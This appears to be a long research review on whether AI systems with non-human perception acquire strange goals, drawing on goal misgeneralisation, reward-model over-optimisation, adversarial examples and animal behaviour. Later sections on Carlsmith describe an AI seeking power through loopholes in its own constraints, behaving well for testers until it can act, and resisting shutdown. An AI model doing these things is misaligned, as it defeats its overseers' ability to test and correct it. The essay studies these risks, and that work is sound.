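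The puzzle comes from how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so the agent can use either one to find a yellow line and earn the same reward. Suppose it learns to rely on the green grid. A red line doesn't appear in that grid, so the agent goes to the yellow gem and appears to care about colour. But a green line looks the same in that grid as the yellow training line, so the agent prefers it to the gem and appears to care about shape.

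Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation on 100 new agents, trained against a black background because the original textures did not spread evenly over the three grids. The agents divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that favour green lines over red ones should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

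Something else must account for the rest. The researchers trained another 100 agents to find a red line on black, which shows up in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralisation. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again divided about evenly, and the researchers say they cannot explain this. Only one of 512 agents trained to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

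This is the clearest case so far of a perceptual quirk that shapes a goal. People have no conscious access to separate colour channels, and no ordinary person would care about brightness in the green channel for its own sake. An agent that reliably seeks it has a small strange motivation by the definition used here, as far as the term applies to something so simple.

But nobody could have inferred an agent's goal from its design, because all 100 agents in a batch had the same network, reward and training procedure. An engineer who knew how the agents received colour could have identified possible goals, such as pursuing the red channel, the green channel or the shape, but not which one a given agent had acquired. That required testing the agent on objects that distinguished between these goals.

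This result only partly supports inferring motives from errors. A system with odd perception might learn odd goals, but a perceptual error in one system is weak evidence about the particular goal of another, even a near copy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by D'Amour and colleagues, who retrained models in several fields with new random seeds and found that standard test scores stayed the same while behaviour on unfamiliar inputs changed. The problem therefore extends beyond mazes, although the evidence about goals comes from mazes. The colour-channel effect may be rarer elsewhere, since real photographs seldom contain pure colours.

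### How often training has to separate the cues

If an agent learns the wrong goal because two cues always coincide, the obvious remedy is to separate them during training. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent then went for the coin wherever it was placed.

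In large environments, though, the situations that separate two goals may be much rarer. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how rare they must be for a wrong goal to go uncorrected in training. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal calls for different behaviour from a proxy goal, a rival that usually coincides with it. An agent that always pursues the proxy averages at most α below the best possible score. Real training stops within some margin ε of that score. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained.

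Suppose the goals call for different behavior in only one training level in 1,000, and training tolerates a shortfall of 0.01. An agent that scores zero on all of those levels loses only 0.001 on average, which is well within the tolerance. The theorem shows only that such an agent is possible, but training did produce such agents in the paper's experiments. A simulated mouse trained with cheese in the corner of a maze kept running to the corner after the cheese was moved, unless about 10% of the training levels had already placed the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading cue was a dish under the cheese, separating the two in about 1% of training levels was enough to prevent the error.

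They also tested a remedy based on regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. A second program keeps selecting the levels where the agent's regret is highest. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come to dominate its training. In theory, near-perfect training of this kind rules out the wrong goal under any mix of levels. In their tests, every version of the remedy worked in the cheese-in-the-corner game when the right and wrong goals led to different behavior on 1% of levels. The strongest version worked in all three of their games even at the lowest share they tried, one level in 100,000.

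That version relied on knowing the best possible score for each level. When the program had to estimate that score in the game with keys and chests, the method did worse than ordinary training. Someone must also be able to create the separating situations and reward the right behaviour in them. Developers can do this only where they already know the right answer, as Goodfellow and colleagues did when they retrained their digit reader.

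Sometimes a single answer from a person can settle an underspecified goal, once somebody has found the right question. Armstrong and colleagues designed an agent that looked at pictures from the new coin levels, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person picked the right one by choosing between two pictures. After more training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The researchers were promoting their company's proprietary method and tested it on a single game, so the result is little evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

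### Whether training history makes goals predictable

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared agents with different training histories and found more order in their learned goals than the seed experiments suggest. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them a second time with another object. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

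Brown and Young first asked whether the agents' choices were consistent. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that an object with a much higher score should nearly always win. If an agent chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses, no set of scores could describe it. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs, where guessing would get half of them right. Nothing in the training had required a consistent ranking. Consistency across so many situations is better evidence of a motivation than a single choice between a gem and a line.

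The agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour, the reverse of the original maze result. As with the texture scores of image networks, the preference seems to depend on the network and the objects as well as on any general tendency. Training history also affected the agents' choices. After the second round, agents were still somewhat drawn to features they had learned to pursue in the first, even when those features had played no part in the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, agents became more drawn to it and less drawn to the new feature than they otherwise would have been. Reversing the order of the rounds could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

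Brown and Young used these regularities to build a simple model that predicts an agent's choices in new environments from its training history. They report that it also works for kinds of history on which they had not fitted it. If something similar holds for larger systems, developers could use what they know of a system's training history to predict which features it is likely to pursue, even when its goals are strange. Whether it does hold is very uncertain, because the evidence comes from objects with two properties in an 8 by 8 maze. But today's leading models do go through several stages of training, so the persistence of early goals could matter for them too.

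### Extending human ratings to new actions

In these games, a program supplied the reward. Developers often want a system to learn from people's approval instead, but people can rate only a small share of the actions it might take. The system has to extend their ratings to new actions that seem similar. Its representation determines which actions seem similar, so on the content route, a non-human representation should lead to non-human values.

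Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, first derived this result for simple learners with fixed similarity judgements. In the smallest case, the learner knows people's ratings of two actions, y0 and y1, and predicts the rating of a third:

prediction = c_g (y0 + y1) / (s² + c_p)

Here c_g is how similar the new action seems to each of the known ones, c_p is how similar the known ones seem to each other, and s² is the similarity of an action to itself. The formula holds when the new action seems equally similar to both known ones. A larger c_p lowers the prediction because two nearly identical examples provide little more information than one.

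Suppose people have rated shoplifting and taking money from a tip jar at −2 each, on a scale from −3 to 3. Let s² be 1 and c_p be 0.5. The learner must now predict a rating for taking a parcel from a neighbour's doorstep. A learner that represents this action much as people do, with c_g = 0.6, predicts 0.6 × (−4) / 1.5 = −1.6. A learner that represents it as having little resemblance to the rated actions, with c_g = 0.1, predicts about −0.27. The second learner has accepted both ratings but still treats stealing a parcel as almost harmless.

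The prediction changes more when a learner misjudges how new actions relate to familiar ones than when it misjudges how the familiar ones relate to each other. If c_g falls by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2, the prediction moves from −1.6 to about −0.53. If c_p falls by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.1, the prediction moves from −1.6 to about −2.18.

When a new action resembles nothing familiar, c_g approaches zero and so does the prediction. The learner then lacks a scruple that people have, but it would develop a strange desire only if the action falsely resembled something people value. For example, if parcel theft seemed highly similar to two actions that people had rated +2, with the other numbers unchanged, the learner would predict +1.6 and look for opportunities to steal parcels.

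### What happened with ten human values

To test the prediction, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 on one of ten values. The researchers then collected similarity judgements from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning program, which could not change it. For 1,000 steps, the program chose among 25 of the actions and received a slightly noisy human rating after each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

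Here, a model's representational alignment is the rank correlation between its similarity judgements and people's. The table shows how strongly alignment correlated with the average human rating of the actions the program chose. In the last column, alignment is calculated only from the similarities between familiar and new actions.

| Value | While learning | On new actions | On new actions, familiar–new similarities only |
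|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, programs with more human-like similarities chose new actions that people rated more highly. For these nine, the correlations are highest in the last column, as the formula suggests. They are lower during learning, presumably because the programs rely less on similarity when they get direct feedback. The exception is the difficulty of an action, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on each person's abilities to reflect a shared human representation.

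Two further tests make it more likely that the similarities caused the effect. When the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarity judgements towards the human ones, the program using them performed better. They also built a deliberately foreign representation, which treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of characters. While learning morality with this representation, a program made choices rated 44 on average, and 594 of its 1,000 choices fell below the midpoint of the scale. With human similarities, the average was 80 and 38 choices fell below the midpoint. When the reward was instead the length of the description, the foreign representation did better during learning. Human-like similarities therefore help a program learn what people value, but they don't help with learning in general.

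This result may not apply directly to a general AI. The programs could not change their representations, but a neural network adjusts its own during training and might bring them closer to the ratings. The task was also limited to repeated choices from short lists, and people supplied every value the programs learned. The experiment shows that a foreign representation can distort a goal someone is trying to teach, but it does not show that one can produce motives nobody asked for.

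Wynn and colleagues also ran a version closer to current systems, in which nine language models, most of them chatbots, played the morality game directly in text. Alignment still correlated with the average rating, but only at 0.1, and most of the models took less than one immoral action on average. The models had evidently already learned a good deal about human moral judgement, so they did not have to learn it all from 25 rated examples.

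### Values inherited from the starting model

A study of reward models avoids the problem of frozen representations. A reward model is a network trained to predict human ratings and then used to score another system's outputs, so its errors can pass into that system's goals. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

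Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", while one built on Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, gave them to forms of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 54 versions of the question posed to the models. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The difference was medium-sized and already existed in the underlying language models before any preference training. It reappeared and persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data.

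So a system's starting point can influence what it later rewards, even when training can change its representations and people supply the preferences. But people care about both love and freedom, and the two model families differ only in degree. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Llama-based models still had more relationship words than achievement words, 3.67 to 2.33 on average. Because the study measured scores for single words, its results can't show whether the two families use different categories or merely learned different patterns of praise from their training text.

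### Whether values require shared concepts

Rane and colleagues go further than Wynn and colleagues by calling shared concepts a prerequisite for aligning values. Their bike-lane example suggests that when an observer does not know which concepts a person is using, several combinations of concepts and preferences can explain the same behaviour, and more observations of the same kind will not show which combination is correct. This is another case of underspecification, this time in the observer's inference about the person.

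For example, the agent that relied on the green channel looks erratic to a person who has only the concepts "yellow" and "line", because it seems to choose by colour when the alternative is a red line and by shape when the alternative is a green one. Its choices become simple and predictable once that person has the concept of a colour channel.

Representational alignment does not seem to be a prerequisite for learning from ratings. The 20 language models' similarity judgements correlated with people's at only 0.06 to 0.40, yet programs that used them could still learn something about human values. Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient. A rating directly records what people think of an action, whereas the learner has to interpret behaviour. Shared concepts become more important when the learner has to judge actions unlike any that people have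 rated.

It also matters which concepts are shared. The representation based on description length was disastrous for learning morality because the learner had to use it for that purpose. A network that misreads an altered panda has an odd boundary between pandas and gibbons, but a system built on it might still group thefts together much as people do. Judging that system's values would require measuring how it groups the actions its goals concern. Its errors with animal pictures are at best indirect evidence of this.

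## What happens when a system optimises an imperfectly learned concept

A system that groups actions almost exactly as people do could still act badly, because how much a small error in a concept matters depends on how the system uses the concept. The best-known dispute about this concerns pictures of human faces.

### The dispute over faces

The dispute goes back to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. He argued that if someone listed everything people value but forgot one item, the best future according to that list might be nearly worthless. If the list left out boredom, for example, that future might be one excellent moment repeated over and over.

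Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose does not look normal, but networks that learn faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. Grace looked at computer-generated portraits on the website thispersondoesnotexist.com and found almost none with obviously wrong anatomy, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A network trained on many examples is more likely to get many things slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky's argument has little bearing on errors of that kind.

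Grace also argues that an AI's values need not match human values perfectly. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future shaped by them should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. She thinks an AI's values might differ from human values by more than people's values differ from each other, because training uses a limited number of examples and because a system that understood its situation might only pretend to have the intended values. If the system isn't pretending, she thinks the difference could be very small.

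The portraits did not reassure Soares. He wanted to see the image that such a system rates as most face-like, and he doubted that it would look human. He worried that an AI with goals would look for whatever scored highest, which might be very different from a typical example.

The portraits came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. Some commenters objected that the generator does not maximise a face score. Its closest equivalent to a "most face-like" picture is the one it makes when all the random numbers are set to zero, the middle of their range. One commenter tried this and got a normal face.

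Soares's defenders answered that he must have meant the picture that the discriminator scores highest, because an AI that pursues a goal also has to score possible outcomes. They compared this to someone who wants an excellent essay. That person wants the essay that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word repeated to the end. The score therefore has to be accurate even for essays unlike those in training.

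The other side pointed to diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. A second network can steer each step towards a requested subject, so the result is both typical and high-scoring. Too much steering makes the pictures less realistic, but users can keep it moderate. An AI might similarly choose good plans from among familiar kinds.

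The defenders replied that this method gives up some quality to keep the result typical. That matters little for faces, because the faces people want are typical. But a plan for something nobody has done before can't be typical, so the system would have to rely on its score where training had given it the least guidance.

The analogy with faces has other weaknesses. People can judge a portrait by looking at it, but a plan may look good and have harmful effects that nobody notices. If people's judgements are the training signal, the system may learn to make plans that look good to them. The stakes also differ. A website that produces one monstrous face in a million loses almost nothing, and its developers can correct the fault, whereas an AI that controls something important might make an irreversible mistake.

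Grace's argument still holds in a narrower form. She asked whether learning leaves out something important, and the portraits are good evidence that it often does not. That counts against an earlier version of the pessimistic case, made by Yudkowsky in 2008, which described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good" that no set of training examples could fully convey. Soares's defenders said they had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values and had doubted only that it would care about them. None of this shows that a concept learned well enough to produce typical cases would also work as a goal.

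### Recognising, producing and searching

A system can use its concept of a cat to recognise cats in pictures it receives, produce typical pictures of cats, or search for the picture with the highest cat score. The search favours pictures that the system mistakenly scores too high, because the error makes them more likely to be chosen. The other two uses don't especially favour pictures that the system gets wrong.

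Suppose a system scores pictures well, except that it gives one in a million non-cats a higher score than any real cat. If the system receives N pictures of non-cats at random, the chance that at least one of them is such an error is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

For 1,000 pictures, the chance of at least one error is about 0.1%. A generator that produced such errors equally rarely would also have about a 0.1% chance of making at least one in 1,000 attempts. But a system that examines 10 million non-cats and keeps the highest-scoring picture has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one error. It will rank that error above every real cat, even though the scorer's accuracy hasn't changed.

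Real searches can be much more efficient than this, because an attacker can use the gradient to move directly towards a higher score instead of trying millions of pictures at random. Such a search can produce images like the meaningless pattern that a network confidently labelled "cheetah".

Ordinary tests can easily miss these errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay about adversarial examples, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random test points, so its error rate was probably below about 3 in 10 million. But the boundary it had learned was a stretched sphere that crossed the two real spheres in places, so it would mislabel points there. A person would probably have noticed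 much sooner that every point lay at one of two distances from the centre.

It is less clear how to find out what a system counts as the best example. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that current image generators give quite reasonable results when asked in words for the maximally cat-like picture. He leans towards a different test, in which researchers use gradients to search for the picture a network most confidently classifies as a cat. A system may not be able to describe what it would score highest, just as people may not know which possible food would taste best to them. He adds that nobody knows what a similar search would find in people, though some animals prefer exaggerated imitations to the real thing.

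### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers have measured the same problem in language models. Developers often use a reward model to improve another model's answers. In the simplest method, best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n increases, the winning score rises, but part of the increase comes from the reward model's mistakes. When selecting for those mistakes lowers the real quality of the answers, researchers call it over-optimisation.

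Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, used them to select answers, and checked how the large model scored those answers.

They found that the true reward from best-of-n selection followed a simple curve:

true reward = d(a − b·d)

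Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, which measures how far selection has shifted the probabilities of answers. For best-of-n selection, this divergence is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number a measures how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. The starting model has a reward of zero.

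The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the true reward peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The table shows the curve for the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

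In this example, choosing from 16 answers gives 90% of the possible benefit. Beyond about 147 answers, choosing from more makes the true result worse, although the reward model's scores keep rising. With 24 million answers, the chosen answer is no better than the starting model's first attempt.

If a better reward model halved b, the peak would move to d = 4. The largest possible benefit would double, and selecting from more answers would keep improving the result until there were about 24 million to choose from. A moderate improvement in the score can make much more optimisation safe, which supports Grace's view that closeness matters. But the curve still turns down eventually, which supports Soares. The formula was fitted to data and may not hold as far out as the last rows of the table.

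In the example, quality declines gradually, and a developer who checks the true reward can stop near the peak, so these experiments do not show that over-optimisation leads to catastrophe. Stopping in time would be harder if people could not judge the results, or if the system ran the search itself and nobody controlled how far it went.

A search over a small set of options can also turn out well. When the reward models that Christian and colleagues examined scored every word in their vocabularies, the highest-scoring words were forms of "Love" or "Freedom", which people readily understand as answers. But a single word leaves much less room for strange combinations than a long answer or a plan. The top word also depended on the model each reward model was trained from, and a search will tend to turn a slight inherited bias of that kind into a clear preference.

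### Whether training can remove the errors

Maximising a learned concept would be much safer if developers could remove the errors that a search might find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats whether they can do so as a main point of disagreement about the future of AI. The title comes from a 2018 comment by Yudkowsky, who expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, meaning special inputs that the network treats as normal but that break the rule people intended. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also predicted that when people began trying to build general AI, every competitive training method would leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

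Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was more optimistic. He thought a network must be larger to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most natural pictures correctly. But he thought training on adversarial examples would probably work, given enough capacity and data.

Such training makes the search for errors part of the learning process. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the aim as

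min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's adjustable numbers, and L the size of the network's error. The inner part finds the change δ to the picture, no larger than ε, that causes the greatest error. The outer part adjusts the network to reduce that error. This method loosely resembles the regret-based remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested on game-playing agents.

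The method changed what successful attacks looked like. When Madry and colleagues trained a network this way on handwritten digits, its accuracy collapsed only after fairly large changes to the images, and many of those changes made sense to people. The attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or removed the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Some of the altered digits still contained meaningless specks, and other kinds of attack could fool the network.

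Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a similar effect with photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They trained networks to resist alterations of up to size 10, on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130. They then searched for alterations of up to size 30 that changed the networks' labels. These also changed the labels people gave after seeing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, for example from one animal to another, while random alterations of size 30 had no effect on people.

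*Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively concludes from this evidence that removing the squiggles may be feasible, perhaps with more computing power. That seems fair for small changes to pictures. It weakens the inference from perceptual errors to strange motives, because some of the strangest-looking errors may come from a training method that developers can improve. But the essay also warns that a function that nearly always judges actions correctly may still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

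The same training would be hard to apply to values, because developers lack the ready-made correct answers they have for altered pictures. One reader of the essay considered asking people to judge each new situation, but pointed out that this would be slow and that people's judgements might also have errors that a search could exploit. Gaziv and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, since their experiment used pictures that changed people's answers.

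Another reader doubted that every important category has a boundary a robust classifier could learn. Whether a business plan will succeed, for example, may depend on tiny details, so two nearly identical plans could have opposite outcomes. Others replied that a complicated boundary is still real, and that the difficulty comes from the learning method. Either way, a score that is accurate for ordinary business plans might be badly wrong for one designed to score highly.

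Stanislav Fort, a machine-learning researcher, proposes that robustness in vision is a small-scale version of the alignment problem. People can recognise a tortoise but cannot write down how they do it, so they teach machines by example. Developers try to convey human values in much the same way. In both cases, the machine's answers match people's on nearly everything that ordinary tests cover, but there are so many possible inputs that even a tiny proportion of errors can be a very large number. A deliberate search will find errors that random tests almost always miss.

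Fort infers that researchers will have to solve the vision problem on the way to solving alignment, and that their failure so far is a bad sign. He regards training on adversarial examples as manual patching, since it finds and removes errors one at a time. He compares it to the safety rules in chatbots, which users regularly get around. His own method draws on human vision and processes each picture at several resolutions. He reports that it matched or exceeded the best existing robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less computing power. Nevertheless, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy showed in 2026 that attacks were still succeeding against leading commercial models.

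Vision is a useful comparison because it has clear tests and correct answers that people can check. If researchers can't make a concept robust under those conditions, they have less reason to expect success with values. But Fort's claim that they must succeed in vision first is too strong. A system might act safely even if its concept has errors an attacker could exploit, as long as neither an attacker nor the system itself searches for them. Success in vision wouldn't be enough either, because developers would still need correct answers about values.

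Fort also believes that people have no weakness comparable to adversarial examples that an attacker could exploit, even with full knowledge of the brain. Gaziv and colleagues' results make this less certain. They changed people's judgements with alterations that were small compared with the usual difference between photographs, though much larger than the faintest ones that fool ordinary networks.

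### Goals to maximise and actions to reject

In an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith grants that today's methods may well produce AI systems with strange motives, and that a system pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal with extreme force could create a world people would find worthless. But he does not think developers need to build a system whose long-term goals are safe to maximise. He thinks they need one that follows instructions and rejects dangerous options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

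Carlsmith compares rejecting dangerous actions to classifying pictures of cats. Image models are vulnerable to adversarial examples that would not fool people, yet they are often reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in training. Similarly, a system that has to reject dangerous actions must classify the options in front of it correctly, but it does not have to find the action that best fits a concept. He therefore expects errors in this kind of motive to matter less than errors in a goal that a system maximises.

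His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the AI uses schmonesty only to rule out certain actions, it may still reject every lie that matters in practice. Two honest people can likewise disagree about some far-fetched cases and both be trustworthy in an unusual situation. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, and doesn't usually look for the most honest action possible.

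Another advantage of a filter is that developers who are unsure where the boundary lies can have the system reject borderline actions too. This makes the system less useful, and Carlsmith warns that a constraint with too much weight could make it excessively averse to risk, but its mistakes would mostly be refusals. Developers can't add a comparable safety margin to a system that maximises a flawed score.

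Carlsmith argues that even if a system did maximise schmonesty, it would not necessarily be dangerous. The most schmonest action might be odd without involving an attempt to gain power. A system that wants a long-term outcome has a general reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any such outcome, but a system that wants its present action to have a certain quality usually has no such reason. Carlsmith has seen arguments that a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a worthless future, but no similar argument that a slightly wrong rule for rejecting actions leads to a catastrophe.

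In vision tests by Li and colleagues, the best models matched or outperformed people on unfamiliar distortions, although they often erred on different pictures. A system can therefore be highly reliable even if its errors are unlike people's. But nobody had searched for distortions that would fool each model, so the result supports Carlsmith's case only when nobody has selected the system's options to exploit its errors.

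A capable system might do that selecting itself. Carlsmith discusses this objection under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor". Suppose an AI wants to achieve some long-term goal but also has a motive not to lie. If gaining power would help, it may look for a way to gain power that does not count as lying under its own concept. It could then use any method that humans would consider lying but its concept does not cover.

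The effect of an imperfectly learned concept depends on how many plans the system considers. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 forbidden plans. If an AI considers 20 plans and five of them are forbidden, the chance that the filter lets one through is about 0.05%. If it considers 10 million plans and a million are forbidden, about 100 will get through. If forbidden plans score higher than permitted ones, the AI will choose one of those 100. Although the filter only classifies plans, the search for the best remaining plan favours those it wrongly let through.

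Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but thinks it is partly separate from the problem of strange concepts, because even an AI with a perfectly human concept of lying might find a dangerous plan that involved no lies. Much also depends on how many dangerous options the AI has, which developers can limit by restricting what it can access, especially while AI systems are only moderately capable. The motive then has to work only in the situations the AI meets, although some of those will be new. He concedes that developers will want some systems to pursue long-term results when instructed to, so they can't avoid the tension entirely.

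He also worries that strange concepts make a system's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. An AI that could destroy the world needs to be far more reliable than an image classifier. An AI with long-term goals might also mislead the people testing it, which a classifier never tries to do, by behaving well only until it had a chance to act on those goals. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives, though it might work. He hopes that earlier, less capable systems can help researchers find a better approach.

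Carlsmith suggests studying the question directly by training a system to reject bad options of one kind and then testing it on other kinds. If researchers chose the new options at random, the test would measure only how well the system recognises them. To address the objection about search, they would also have to let a capable optimiser look for bad options that the system accepts.

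## Checking the link in animals and people

People can check whether strange perception brings strange motives by looking at minds they already know. If the two generally went together, animals with senses very unlike human ones should want things that people find bizarre or cannot identify, and people with unusual senses should want different things than other people do.

### Ticks and bats

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, used the tick to show how little of its surroundings an animal may perceive. His term for the world as an animal perceives and acts on it was Umwelt. On his account, the female tick is blind and deaf, and her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, and then drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for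 a hairless spot and feeds. Otherwise, she climbs back up.

Von Uexküll added that a tick that has pierced an artificial membrane will drink any fluid of the right temperature. No person would mistake warm water for blood, but the tick's goal is still easy to identify, because she needs a meal of blood before she lays her eggs. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he compares her to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. He asks only whether butyric acid matters to the tick, not how it smells to her.

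Real ticks use more cues than this. Long, Maskell and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks*, list carbon dioxide, body heat, infrared radiation, vibration and many odours. They tested 31 microbes from the skin glands of a deer and found that ten made ticks stay nearby and ten others repelled them. *Ticks home in on body heat* describes two species that can hunt actively as well as wait in ambush. These extra cues don't make the tick's perception any more human, and biologists still have no doubt about what it wants.

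A tick is easy to predict partly because it can do so little, which will not be true of a general AI. Bats are a harder test. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the bat "a fundamentally alien form of life". Most bats find their way by sonar. They send out high-pitched shrieks and compare them with the echoes to judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture, much as people do by sight. But Nagel saw no reason to think that perceiving by sonar feels like anything a person can experience or imagine.

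His argument is about experience, and he doubted that an animal's having experience implied anything about its behaviour. A biologist can predict that a hungry insect-eating bat will chase a moth, even without knowing what the chase is like for the bat. The biologist relies on where bats fly, what they eat and what they choose when they can't have everything. If bats also sought out certain echoes because they enjoyed them, a person who couldn't imagine the enjoyment could still discover the preference from the bats' choices.

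Bats make a perceptual error that a person would find absurd, but their motive, thirst, is easy to understand. In *Innate recognition of water bodies in echolocating bats*, Greif and Siemers (2010) found that wild bats of 15 species treated large smooth plates as water and tried to drink from them. They did so even when their other senses gave conflicting information, and so did young bats that had never encountered a pond.

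### When a cue misdirects a drive

In these cases the animal's senses lead it to the wrong object, and we can tell from that object which cue the drive responds to. In the classic example, a herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, which makes the parent bring up food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen presented chicks with model heads to find out what prompted the pecking.

Tinbergen's most famous result needed a correction. In his original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) explain in *Tinbergen revisited*. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures. When ten Cate and colleagues showed all the models equally often, the chicks did prefer red. The chicks in the original experiment had lost interest in the red model because they were shown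 it more often.

In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip than at a realistic bill. Biologists call such an exaggerated imitation a supernormal stimulus. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks*, Ross-Smith (2009) studied which features of the rod produced the effect in a related species, in one experiment adding them to a model head one at a time.

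| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Increase over plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.41 | – |
| Head with thinner bill | 10.50 | 0.09 |
| Head with longer bill | 11.05 | 0.64 |
| Head with added red | 13.94 | 3.53 |
| Head with white stripes | 17.09 | 6.68 |
| Striped red rod | 20.91 | 10.50 |

The four separate increases add up to about 10.9, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5. The chicks seem to have added up their responses to separate features without requiring that the whole look like a bird. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in much the same way. The result also resembles the over-optimisation of reward models, because the highest response goes to something unlike the ordinary cases. But a second experiment did not clearly reproduce the rod's advantage. The plain head drew 20.09 pecks and the rod 21.95, a difference that could be due to chance.

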